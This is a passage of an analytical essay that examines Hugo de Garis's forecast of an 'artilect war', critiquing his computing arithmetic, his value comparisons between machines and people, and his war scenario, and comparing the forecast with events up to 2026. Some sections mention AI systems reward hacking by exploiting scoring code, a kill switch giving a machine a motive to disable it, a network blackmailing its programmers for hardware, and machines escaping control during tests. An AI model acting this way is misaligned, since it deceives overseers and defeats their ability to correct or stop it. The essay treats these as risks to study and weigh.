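De Garis knows that heat would make such a machine explode, and his solution is reversible computing. An ordinary AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a computer, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is zero, you cannot tell which of three possible inputs produced it, so the gate has destroyed information, and this releases heat. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs, and you can always work out the inputs from the outputs. A computer made of such gates could work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to its starting state without erasing anything. De Garis ranks this among the greatest scientific discoveries of the 20th century, because a computer that gives off no heat could be any size.

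The machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible. At a typical density for rock, its 10⁴⁰ atoms would make a ball about six kilometres across, much smaller than the asteroids "hundreds of kilometers across" that de Garis mentions. In space it could lose heat only by radiation from its surface. At room temperature it would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts, which allows some 2 × 10³¹ erasures a second. The machine could therefore erase only about one bit in every 5 × 10²³ flips. Correcting random errors normally means erasing information, so it would have to run almost without error. Physics World describes reversible computing as possible but extremely challenging. It also reports the physicist Eric Lutz's point that erasure has to happen very slowly to come near Landauer's minimum, whereas de Garis wants every atom to switch in a femtosecond.

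Heat is a less serious problem for the Cosmists than this suggests, because a machine could lose 24 of de Garis's 39 zeros and still be formidable. Even if engineers never built a reversible computer, the same ball could perform 2 × 10³¹ flips a second, about 10¹⁵ times as many as a brain and over 200,000 times as many as all human brains combined.

The machine's size also limits how fast it could think as a whole. Light takes about 20 microseconds to cross six kilometres, and in that time each atom could switch 20 billion times. During a single switch, light travels a third of a micrometre, less than the length of a typical bacterium, so nearly all of the machine is too far away to exchange signals with any given atom in that time. De Garis calculates that an artilect could do the work of a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds, or in picoseconds if it spread the work over the whole asteroid.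 But light travels only a third of a millimetre in a picosecond. A fast nerve signal crosses a human brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, so a thought that involved the whole asteroid would be perhaps 75 times faster than a human one, far short of a million. Such a machine might be more like an enormous population exchanging messages than a single thinker.

De Garis suggests that quantum computing makes even his largest numbers far too small, because a quantum computer with N bits can handle 2ᴺ states at once. This is misleading because measuring the machine yields only one result, and programmers can exploit the many states only for certain kinds of problem. In a search through an unsorted list, the best possible quantum method reduces a trillion steps to about a million, rather than to one.

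### From speed to intelligence

De Garis admits that massive speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", but calls them prerequisites. In 2008 he added that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". In 2011, a Japanese machine passed 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, but the added speed did not make it more intelligent. The AI systems of the 2020s owe much to faster hardware, which supports de Garis's view that speed is necessary. But the hardware produces no intelligent behavior until someone trains a model on it.

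Even with good software, ability need not grow in proportion to speed. A simple chess program that examines every line of play faces about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If it ran 10³⁹ times faster, it could look about 25 moves further ahead, counting the moves of both sides. Its play would improve greatly, but not by a factor of 10³⁹. De Garis hopes that neuroscientists will find the features of the brain that go with a high IQ, plot them on a graph and extend the line. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so it can't show that a mind is a trillion times as intelligent as Einstein's.

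De Garis makes a similar leap about knowledge. He assumes that human knowledge doubles every ten years, and estimates that ten billion people perform about 10³⁵ bit flips in that time. An artilect could perform 10²⁰ times as many in a second, so he concludes that it could add 10²⁰ times the sum of human knowledge every second. Here he treats knowledge as the product of thinking alone. He expects artilects to carry out experiments, but many experiments can't be hurried, and an artilect would still have to wait for light from a distant star to arrive.

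Terrans still have reason to worry, because a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people could be dangerous, and a far larger gap seems physically possible. But the Cosmists' arithmetic depends on a specific, enormous number for how much more intelligent an artilect would be, and that number doesn't follow from the capacity of its hardware.

### From intelligence to moral worth

De Garis does not explain why worth should increase with intelligence at any particular rate. By speed, his asteroid equals 10³⁹ brains. By memory, it equals only 10¹⁸, based on his own estimate that a trillion bits could simulate a nerve cell. Yet he gives its worth as 10²⁴ people in the manuscript and 10³⁶ in the essay. These figures match the numbers of atoms he gives elsewhere for an apple and for the essay's asteroid, so he may have reused those counts, or he may simply like counting in trillions.

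Speed alone does not give something worth. Since 2022, the fastest supercomputers have performed more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, which by that measure would make each of them worth at least a hundred people, but few people would say that firefighters should save a supercomputer before a person. Most people also don't believe that someone who is 10 per cent more intelligent has a 10 per cent stronger claim to rescue.

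De Garis's comparison between people and mosquitoes gives the Cosmists a better argument. Most people think a human life matters far more than a mosquito's, and the difference between human and mosquito minds is surely part of the reason. If minds matter more as they become richer, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the scale stopped at humans. Many philosophers think it does stop near there, because they hold that every being that can reason and plan has the same basic rights, however clever it is. But even if the scale continues past humans, it might rise slowly. If worth were proportional to the number of zeros in a mind's processing speed, an artilect with 55 zeros would be worth between three and four people with 16 each.

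A Cosmist could instead count good experiences rather than intelligence. If an artilect could live through 10³⁰ happy human lifetimes every second, its value would come from those lifetimes, and a very large number would no longer be absurd. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar being in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monster" gains so much happiness from whatever it consumes that, if total happiness is all that counts, everyone else ought to sacrifice themselves to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total well-being, but this Cosmist would have to welcome the monster. De Garis, though, mostly praises what artilects could know and do, and says very little about whether they would enjoy it.

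### The break-even chance

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one artilect really is worth 10²⁴ people. A standard way to weigh a gamble is by its expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces an artilect, and assume the worst about everything else, so that the attempt is certain to kill all 8 billion people alive. The gamble breaks even when:

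p × 10²⁴ = 8 × 10⁹, so p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

A chance of 8 in 10¹⁵, or one in 125 trillion, is about the chance of winning a lottery with odds of one in eleven million twice in a row. Anything better than that would justify certain extinction. The answer changes completely with the exchange rate between artilects and people:

| Number of people one artilect is worth | Chance of success that justifies certain extinction |
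|---|---|
| 1 | No chance is high enough |
| 10¹⁰ | 80 per cent |
| 10¹² | 0.8 per cent |
| 10¹⁸ (the ratio of memory) | 8 in 10⁹ |
| 10²⁴ (the manuscript) | 8 in 10¹⁵ |
| 10³⁶ (the essay) | 8 in 10²⁷ |

De Garis published both of the last two rates in 2001, yet the break-even chance under one is a trillion times smaller than under the other. No discovery about artilects explains the difference. Accepting either rate already means accepting the conclusion, so the multiplication should not persuade anyone who rejects both.

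The example also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the part of the universe within humanity's reach could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a century each. If human extinction prevented all of these lives, one artilect worth 10²⁴ people would not justify the loss even if success were certain. At the essay's rate, the gamble again breaks even, at a one in ten thousand chance of success. A Cosmist could change the result by counting many artilects instead of one, and a Terran could change it by counting more planets, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to build the machine.

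Cosmists who take their exchange rate seriously should also be very patient. If one artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, raising the chance of success by a single percentage point is worth 10²² people, over a trillion times the present population. It would be worth waiting centuries for that improvement. And if humanity died in a failed attempt, nobody would be left on Earth to try again. The arithmetic favours building artilects eventually, but it also gives Cosmists a strong reason to keep people alive in the meantime.

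### Three attitudes to extinction

De Garis defines a Cosmist as someone who, among other things, accepts a risk of human extinction, though he says extinction would be the worst calamity in human history. Accepting that risk is different from being willing to trade lives for an artilect or wanting humanity to disappear.

De Garis attributes willingness to trade lives to a smaller group, the more fanatical Cosmist leaders. In the chapter on the war, he imagines them as former industrial giants, visionary scientists and other people with powerful egos, "cold hearted enough and logical enough" to give up a billion human lives for one godlike artilect. He is discussing whether such leaders would risk killing billions in a war, so the Cosmists might cause these deaths themselves. He denies being this type of Cosmist, who could make the sacrifice "with equanimity". When he asks himself whether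 he would continue if he knew for certain that billions would die, he says that his cold side would push ahead but his human side finds the idea repulsive, and that he will have to live with the dilemma.

Nobody in the manuscript wants extinction for its own sake. The fanatical leaders come closest, since they would regard an artilect rising "from the ashes of human extinction" as nature's way, but even they would be content if the artilects flew off and left humanity unharmed.

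De Garis attributes the exchange rate to Cosmists in general in the introduction and later to the "diehard" ones, and in the essay he adopts a higher rate himself. He ranks extinction as the smaller tragedy. That does not by itself make him willing to cause it, but someone who reasoned only from that ranking would have to choose extinction if it were the only way to get an artilect.

Expected value makes it even harder to distinguish the ordinary Cosmist from the fanatic. A one-in-eight chance of killing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as killing one billion for certain. Most people see a great moral difference between running a risk and deliberately sacrificing other people's lives, but an ordinary Cosmist can appeal to that difference only by admitting that something besides the totals matters.

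De Garis also expects the Cosmists to discuss how small the risk of extinction would have to be to count as "acceptable". If an artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, the size of the risk hardly matters, because even certain extinction would be acceptable if the chance of success were better than one in 125 trillion. Cosmists who insist on a small risk have a more reasonable position, but they can't use this exchange rate to support it, because they must give human beings far more weight than it does.

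### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that an artilect might not be conscious. If it felt nothing, then on many views of ethics it would have no worth in itself. A consequentialist can answer by treating this as one more uncertainty. Suppose there is only one chance in a trillion that an artilect would be conscious, and that a conscious one would be worth 10²⁴ people. Its expected worth is still 10¹² people, and a 0.8 per cent chance of building it would justify certain extinction. Even very strong doubts about consciousness therefore don't defeat the argument once someone has accepted this exchange rate between artilects and people.

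They weaken the argument more when combined with doubts about whether an artilect would be happy. A being able to enjoy 10²⁴ times as much as a person might also be able to suffer 10²⁴ times as much. If misery were even slightly more likely than happiness, and equally intense, the expected value of building an artilect would be hugely negative. A consequentialist might reply that an intelligent being would redesign itself to be happy. That is a reasonable guess if the being cares how it feels, but it is hard to be confident about a mind that de Garis calls unfathomable.

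Other critics would object even if the artilect were certain to be happy, because the people at risk have rights and most of them would not have consented. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. A person may accept pain today for a benefit next year, but when some people suffer so that others can gain, those who suffer are not compensated. Here humans would bear the risk, while an artilect would receive most of the benefit.

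The consequentialist has a good answer to the simplest version of this objection. Societies impose risks of death without unanimous consent whenever they build roads or power stations, and a rule against all such risks would forbid almost everything. Many philosophers who believe in rights also think rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, for instance when violating one person's rights is the only way to save a million people. If there is any such threshold, 10²⁴ must surely exceed it. But the people endangered by roads generally use them too, and governments can change the rules if too many die. The million people in the example already exist and will die without help. An unbuilt artilect is not a victim in this sense, so it is much less clear that its possible value could override anyone's right to live.

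This leads to the question of whether new beings can make up for the loss of existing ones. If only the total matters, killing a person is acceptable as long as a new being adds at least as much to the total as the loss removes. The Princeton ethicist Peter Singer has worked on this problem for decades, mainly in connection with killing animals. He long argued that beings who see themselves as existing over time and have plans for the future are not replaceable. De Garis tried to persuade Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer replied that he was not sure where de Garis's ideas fell between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

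Critics of replaceability often say that morality gives us reason to make people happy, but no reason to create happy people. A consequentialist can reply that if possible lives count for nothing, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, or why it would matter if everyone now alive freely decided to have no children and humanity ended in comfort. Terrans who care about the survival of the species, and not only about their own families, seem to give some weight to people who don't yet exist. But they can coherently give less weight to creating a good life than to saving one, and they can add that parents who lose a child don't get back everything they lost by having another. On that view, an artilect's good life would count for something, but its value could not simply cancel 8 billion deaths.

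The last objection is to the arithmetic. In 2009 Bostrom described a problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an immense reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. The victim doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A way of making decisions is flawed if anyone can control the outcome by naming a large enough number. The same reasoning would make even a Cosmist give up a guaranteed artilect for a tiny chance of a femtolect, de Garis's imagined successor to the artilect. He estimates that a femtolect could process 10²⁴ times as much information as an artilect. If worth rises in proportion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a femtolect is a trillion times better than a guaranteed artilect.

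Ignoring very small chances creates its own problem, because people who disregard every risk below some cut-off can end up disregarding a million such risks that together make disaster likely. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that any rule for such choices must either sometimes stake everything on a tiny chance of a huge gain, sometimes refuse a vastly greater gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, or rank options inconsistently, so that A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. A consequentialist can fairly say that multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability is no stranger than the alternatives.

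De Garis can also avoid the problem because he thinks humanity is likely to succeed in building artilects. At a 50 per cent chance of success, his argument doesn't rely on odds of one in 125 trillion. But if the attempt is certain to cause extinction, an artilect must still be worth more than 16 billion people to justify the gamble, and de Garis has given no reason to think it is worth even one person.

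## The Terran case and the predicted road to war

De Garis expects the Terrans to be horrified that a Cosmist would even ask how small a risk of extinction is acceptable. They consider the survival of the species "non-negotiable" and would see the question as gambling with it. He gives the Terrans five arguments and tries to put them as passionately as he put the Cosmists', because he says part of him is Terran. He also admits that he chose the names of the two camps to favour his own side.

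### Self-defence

The first argument starts from killing in defence of others. If a burglar is killing your family and you shoot him, a jury will sympathise. If a dictator is killing your country's citizens abroad, your leaders may send troops and argue that a few thousand dead soldiers now are better than a larger war later. De Garis expects the Terrans to apply the same reasoning to the species and, if the Cosmists insist on building artilects, to kill them, by the million if necessary, to save billions.

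Unlike the burglar, who has already started killing, a Cosmist engineer has attacked nobody, and the danger comes from a machine that does not exist yet and might prove harmless. The law of self-defence generally covers attacks that are under way or about to happen. The dictator is a closer comparison, but many people also reject preventive war. De Garis writes that the chance of extermination "may be remote", so his Terrans have to claim that a remote risk to everyone justifies the certain killing of some people.

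That claim brings back the kind of arithmetic the Terrans find repulsive. Suppose that killing 5 million Cosmists would remove a danger to 8 billion people. The killing would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of extermination were above one in 1,600. But de Garis predicts that the Cosmists would fight back and that billions would die. If the war killed 4 billion, the chance of extermination would have to be above 50 per cent. A Terran could lower that figure by counting future generations, since de Garis thinks humanity is more likely to survive a war between humans than an attack by artilects. The Terrans would then be risking billions of existing people for the sake of people who might exist later, which is uncomfortably close to what they accuse the Cosmists of doing.

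### Why nobody can calculate the risk

The Terrans could avoid all this if someone showed that artilects would be safe. De Garis thinks nobody can, and he considers his argument for this very hard to refute. A human brain has about a quadrillion connections, far too many for engineers to specify one by one, so he expects engineers to rely on evolutionary engineering, which keeps the designs that score well. A patient engineer could trace one evolved module step by step, but this would not help much in predicting or designing the next.

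A good score is little evidence of why a machine behaves well. A thousand evolved circuits may all pass the same hundred tests for different reasons, and the differences may show only in a situation nobody tested. One household robot might be gentle because it avoids hurting people and another because gentleness earned points at the factory, yet their test results would be identical. Joining modules makes this worse, because the robot kitten's brain was to have up to 64,000 of them, which gives about two billion possible pairs. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's home will also soon differ from the machine that left the factory.

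Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Three thousand safe days would suggest a risk below one in a thousand per day. The rule works only if future days resemble the tested ones and the machine stays the same, and an artilect that redesigns itself at electronic speed would break both conditions. De Garis's Terrans therefore scoff at any figure the Cosmists offer. They also oppose testing machines of human intelligence or above, because such a machine might escape control during the test.

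De Garis rejects the usual remedies. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots built-in laws against harming people, but an engineer who cannot read an evolved brain would not know where to put such laws, and a later mutation might remove them. A kill switch gives a clever machine a motive to disable it, and if the machine is a network on which millions of jobs depend, people may not dare to use the switch. Some of his correspondents suggested keeping artilects away from weapons. He replies that an artilect could bargain for access by offering, say, a cure for cancer. Here he infers power from intelligence rather quickly, since brilliant people often fail to get what they want from generals, although an artilect might have more to offer.

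The argument refutes the claim that we know the risk is zero, but it does not show that the risk is high. People can sometimes make sensible judgements about things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. But aspirin cannot redesign itself, and people can withdraw a harmful drug, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Researchers also now partly understand neural networks. They can identify some of the patterns inside a network and change its behaviour by altering them. This is more understanding than de Garis expected, though his Terrans would demand much more.

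### People who never agreed

De Garis drops his calm tone for the argument he calls "Cosmist inconsideration" and writes it as a tirade in the Terrans' voice. The Terrans say that the Cosmists may gamble with their own lives but have no right to risk other people's. They add that moving to another planet would not help, because artilects that killed their makers could still come to Earth. The Terrans therefore claim the right to watch every colony, to jail or execute anyone who exceeds the legal limit on machine intelligence, and to destroy a colony that declares independence.

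A Terran can make this complaint without knowing how likely extermination is, since people may reasonably object to others risking their lives without their consent. But the complaint also applies to the Terrans. A first strike that started a world war would endanger billions of people who had agreed to neither the artilects nor the war, and a permanent ban would need a police force with powers over everybody.

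### Fear of difference and the Cyborgists

The argument from fear is the weakest of the five. De Garis imagines that people, who evolved to fear the suddenly unfamiliar, will be afraid of an almost human intelligence in a box in the corner. His Terrans say it hardly matters whether the fear is justified, because it would make several billion people's lives worse and a ban would end it. Fear does harm people, but this reasoning would also support banning anything else that enough people feared, including foreigners. De Garis suggests that the same instinct plays a part in racism.

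He applies the idea to Cyborgists using the example of parents and children. He expects parents to accept genetic engineering that removes diseases and perhaps adds a little height, but he expects few to want a child ten feet tall, or one so intelligent that parent and child can barely talk. A Cyborg with even a grain of artilect matter in its brain would be far stranger. In his view, a mother who gave her baby such an implant would have killed it, because almost none of its thinking would be human.

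This is why he believes that Cyborgists would make the conflict worse. Terrans could recognise a robot but not a person with a hidden implant, so they would begin to suspect neighbours and colleagues. People in rich countries would become Cyborgs sooner than those in poor ones. Some Cosmists might find the first Cyborgs so disturbing that they became Terrans. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that the growing number of Cyborgs would hasten the Terrans' attack, since every conversion would make the enemy stronger. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the podcaster Danaylov (2012) summarises the later version of the forecast, in which the Terrans go to war against both Cosmists and Cyborgists.

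The argument is weakest on the size of the first step towards becoming a Cyborg. De Garis concedes that for a time the human and machine parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally. If that period lasted decades, many Terrans would have relatives with implants. He says people fear what is *suddenly* unfamiliar, so on his own theory a gradual change should frighten them less. Of the peaceful futures he and his friends considered, he finds the one in which everybody becomes a Cyborg "harder to judge".

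### Money and weapons

De Garis describes two forces that would counter the Terrans' fear and help the Cosmists even if nobody believed in Cosmism. The first is economic. He predicts "talkies" that keep lonely people company, "homebots" that clean, and "teacherbots" that adapt to each pupil. Once the world economy depends on such machines, a government that stopped their development would put millions out of work. The industry's leaders would make their products "warm and fuzzy" and avoid talk of godlike intelligence. He calls the result "creeping Cosmism", in which every institution wants a computer a little smarter than the last.

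All this makes it hard to stop useful machines. The Terrans, however, want to ban only machines above a certain level of intelligence, and a company that sold teacherbots below that level could accept such a law. The economic force protects artilects only if customers keep wanting more intelligence beyond the limit.

De Garis considered the military force stronger. He expected the United States and an undemocratic China to become bitter rivals, with neither willing to let the other build the smarter robot soldier. He predicted that public protest would only drive the research into secrecy. Terran scientists would resign from the weapons laboratories, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists, and the laboratories might start to prefer Cosmist recruits.

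The rivalry explains why two governments might both build weapons that neither wants the other to have. It explains less well why either would build an artilect, which by de Garis's definition obeys nobody and so would be no use as a weapon. The arms race leads to artilects only if governments misjudge when they would lose control, or hope to stop just short of that point. They could plausibly make that mistake, but this is a separate argument from the one about national advantage.

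### From household robots to war

De Garis offers his account of the war as one sample scenario and calls its later stages speculation. The scenario starts with talking machines that people like having at home. Owners laugh at the machines' limitations at first, but newer models understand more, and owners begin to ask how smart the makers will let the machines get. This change in attitude requires progress that people can see at home, at a pace that lets them compare one model with the next.

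The unease then becomes political. Governments appoint advisory boards, priests and politicians take up the issue, and fanatics sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs. De Garis's lecture audiences split about evenly when he asked them to vote on building artilects, but he thinks most people will side with the Terrans when the choice becomes real. He assumes that people's fear of the machines will outweigh their affection for them and dependence on them.

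Most people still tolerate the machines until one does serious harm. A homebot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might run out of control, or a network might blackmail its programmers for better hardware. De Garis expects something like this to happen because of Murphy's law. The incident has to be bad enough to frighten the world but not so bad that humans permanently lose control. People also have to blame the machines' intelligence. If they blame a careless company, they will probably demand better engineering and heavy fines.

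Next, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries resist, perhaps including Japan, which could not risk stopping while Korea or China continued. Embargoes and further incidents make them give in, until probably every government is officially Terran. This prediction works only if the economic and military pressure to build such machines is strong enough to delay a ban until people hate each other, but too weak to prevent one anywhere in the end. If the pressure is as strong as de Garis says elsewhere, the ban may never come, and the Cosmists will have no reason to flee.

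After the ban, Cosmists lose their jobs, live under surveillance and go underground. If anyone could build an artilect in a basement, democracies would need something like a police state to enforce the law. A few hundred Cosmists settle on an asteroid, posing as miners, and develop weapons such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroys human brains. When the Terrans discover the colony's purpose, they threaten to vaporise it, and the colonists threaten the Earth in return.

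De Garis compares this standoff to the Cold War, which gives some reason to expect peace, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. But the Terrans could not wait as patiently as the United States and the Soviet Union did, because the Cosmists would be building artilects in the meantime. In the 2008 version, de Garis leaves out the asteroid and explains the war by this pressure alone. Political parties form around the three positions, and the Terrans realise that they must strike before the machines become too strong. They seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, expect the attack and are armed. By then, though, a world government would presumably have ended the rivalry between armies that was supposed to keep the research going.

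In the manuscript, the Cosmists may win, kill billions and then either return to Earth or ignore it and continue their work on artilects. If the Terrans win, they suppress the research more brutally than before, but a new generation takes it up, and the wars repeat "until eventually the Cosmists win". An eventual Cosmist victory would follow if every attempt had a reasonable chance of success. At 10 per cent each, seven attempts would make at least one success more likely than not. But the Cosmists might never win if each defeat makes the next attempt harder, or if a war that kills billions leaves nobody able to build an artilect.

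De Garis also lists eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and doubts them all. In one, the Cosmists flee into deep space and build artilects that leave the solar system. He thinks this "might just be the one that happens", then rejects it because billions of Terrans would out-invent a small colony and hunt it down. Yet the war he predicts depends on a colony of a few hundred people inventing a weapon better than anything on Earth. If the Terrans' numbers would let them out-invent a colony in deep space, the same advantage should let them win the arms race, and the Cosmists would have little to threaten them with.

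### The slow rise

De Garis says the objection that made him think the most is that there might be too little time for these events to unfold. He defines the "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the start of explosive growth. If it is less than about five years, he says, there will be no artilect war, because the two camps will not have had time to form. He reckons that the public would need five to ten years to react. A sudden rise could put artilects beyond human control in seconds, which would make the whole debate "irrelevant" and leave only a war between humans and machines to fear.

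De Garis expected a climbing time of at least ten years, and probably decades, because he thought engineers would have to copy the brain. Neuroscientists would work out one piece at a time, using molecular tools that did not exist yet, and engineers would build each piece into the next model of artilect. He admits that this assumption may be wrong. He also notes that the uncertainty helps the Terrans, since people who cannot tell how much warning they will get have a reason to stop early.

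### Gigadeath

De Garis derives the death toll from a graph in his 2008 paper, which plots 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the trend to billions in the late 21st century. In his February 2001 essay, he had started instead from about 200 million political deaths in the whole 20th century, including purges and genocides. He calls the result the characteristic toll of any major war in the late 21st century, so the figure is not specific to a war over artilects.

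Many different curves can fit three points. With 75 million deaths for the Second World War, a straight line from 1815 through 1945 reaches about 160 million by 2090. The forecast reaches the billions only if deaths multiply by a constant factor, which gives about 9 billion, or nearly everyone. His figure for the Napoleonic Wars is also low. Historians commonly estimate several million deaths, and starting from 5 million cuts the forecast to about 1.5 billion. He leaves out China's Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed perhaps 20 million people, as many as his figure for the First World War. He also leaves out every war after 1945, none of which has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War.

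Scholars disagree about long-run trends in war, but none of the best-known studies supports de Garis's curve. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries. When he adjusted the death tolls of past atrocities for world population, the Second World War ranked only ninth. Some of the older tolls are doubtful, especially the one ranked first, for an eighth-century Chinese rebellion, because it relies on a census taken after the state's record-keeping had collapsed.

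In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb replied that the data show no such decline. War deaths have a fat tail, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of them. Long gaps between such wars are normal, so seven decades without one prove little. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller likewise found no long-run fall in how deadly wars become once they start. He thought a war worse than the two world wars was quite possible within his readers' lifetimes.

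Cirillo, Taleb and Braumoeller argue that most wars stay fairly small, but that any war has a slight chance of growing without obvious limit. This supports de Garis's claim that a war could kill billions, but not his graph, because in their view there is no characteristic toll that rises from century to century. Nuclear weapons are more direct evidence that such a war is possible. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. De Garis could have based his argument on these weapons instead of extrapolating from his graph.

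### Malcolm and Warwick

In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Chris Malcolm (2000), a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, set out to collect arguments against the idea that machines will replace humans as the dominant form of life. He was surprised that "so many well-educated people" took it seriously, and offered to explain why such ideas are "silly". Transhumanism Wiki quotes him describing de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the media's attention.

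Others were more cautious. *The possibility of robot domination*, part of a paper on how to avoid a robot takeover, considers the scenarios of de Garis and the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick and finds them at least logically possible. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, accepts that the widespread use of autonomous machines is an existential danger but denies that AI will make the human race redundant. Even if Malcolm were right about the machines, de Garis's war could still happen, because it is between humans and requires only that enough people believe artilects are coming.

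Warwick is an odd choice as a critic of the forecast. Transhumanism Wiki lists him as one because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare", like the one in the *Terminator* films. Its source is de Garis's own book. The phrase describes how bad the outcome would be, not a flaw in the reasoning. Warwick had himself imagined machines ruling the world by 2050 in *March of the Machines* (1997).

De Garis asked Warwick which side he was on. Warwick took the Terran position and said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt "a shiver go up my spine", because the answer reminded him of the early debates between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, years before the Russian civil war. He called his account of the exchange *First shot in Artilect war fired*. But Warwick had electronics implanted in his arm and wanted people to merge with machines, so the wiki's editors count him as a Cyborgist, part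 of the group that de Garis expected the Terrans to kill.

### The forecast and events up to December 2026

De Garis attached dates to many of his predictions, and enough of them have passed to allow a comparison.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectuals debate artilects vigorously by 2010 | 2001 | A small circle did; most of the public joined in after 2022 |
| Millions own household robots that talk quite well by about 2011 | 2001 | Millions owned robot vacuum cleaners, which did not converse |
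| The world spends hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-like computers by 2011–2021 | 2001 | The whole world's output in 2021 was about 100 trillion dollars |
| American and Chinese weapons planners worry about each other's AI by about 2021 | 2001 | Largely right; a US government commission warned that year that China could overtake America in AI |
| Species dominance is a mainstream issue by 2014, helped by Hollywood | 2012 | Premature; Steven Spielberg shelved one of the two films he was counting on |
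| Molecular robots build things atom by atom by 2020–2030 | 2001 | Not yet |
| The first "interestingly" intelligent artilects appear no earlier than 2030 | 2001 | Fluent conversational machines reached the public in 2022 |

De Garis expected the industry to arrive earlier than it did, and the machines later. His talkies now exist, and people use them on the scale he imagined. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Its engineers trained very large networks to predict text, then trained them further on people's judgements and on scored tasks. They did not need molecular robots to explain the brain first, which removes the main reason de Garis gave for expecting a slow rise, though progress could still slow for other reasons.

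If ChatGPT's release in November 2022 counts as the first sign of intelligence, the five years de Garis thought too short for an artilect war will end in November 2027. It is uncertain whether explosive growth will start by then, but there are signs of acceleration. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), by the independent evaluator METR, rated tasks by how long they take skilled people. It estimated that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and probably faster from 2024.

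Incidents have also begun. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that some recent models had cheated on its tests, for instance by exploiting errors in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. This resembles the risk described in de Garis's complexity argument, since machines selected for their scores may raise them in ways their makers did not intend.

The reaction has so far come mostly through courts and legislatures. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their suit blames a company, not intelligent machines in general, but by late 2026 other plaintiffs were seeking a halt to the development of advanced AI. No country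 has imposed a general ban on advanced AI, and nobody has organised a war over it.

The United States and China are rivals, as de Garis expected, and Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips. But the two governments have also started to talk, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. De Garis's military argument barely allows for such talks, although the Cold War rivals he cites negotiated arms treaties for decades.

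Today's opponents of advanced AI also differ from de Garis's Terrans in what they ask for. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people soon signed it. The ban could be lifted once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. A Terran could not accept those conditions, because no evidence would reduce the risk to zero. People who do accept them can still bargain with the builders over what counts as safe.

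## How sincerely de Garis held the view

De Garis wrote the Terrans' tirade against reckless brain builders while he was trying to build an artificial brain himself. Whether he believed in Cosmism matters to his forecast that millions of people will knowingly accept a risk of extinction for the sake of artilects, because his main evidence in 2001 that anyone could feel this way, apart from the votes at his lectures, was his own attitude. His sincerity doesn't affect the strength of his arguments.

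### From the fence to the Cosmist side

In the paper he wrote in May 1989, de Garis sets out both positions without endorsing either. He compares AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they first heard that colleagues had split the uranium atom. He did not want his field to repeat the mistake.

His ten years of indecision ended when friends called him a hypocrite for demanding a choice from humanity that he would not make himself. He thought this was fair and chose the Cosmists. If he was counting from 1989, he chose in about 1999, which fits his public remarks. On 1 August 1999 the *New York Times Magazine* quoted him as saying that "humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution" and that it was human destiny to create these godlike machines. The quotation comes from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article *Hugo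 de Garis*, which gives only those few sentences, so he may have added reservations. But the remark goes well beyond his 1989 paper, in which he only asked whether such a duty might exist.

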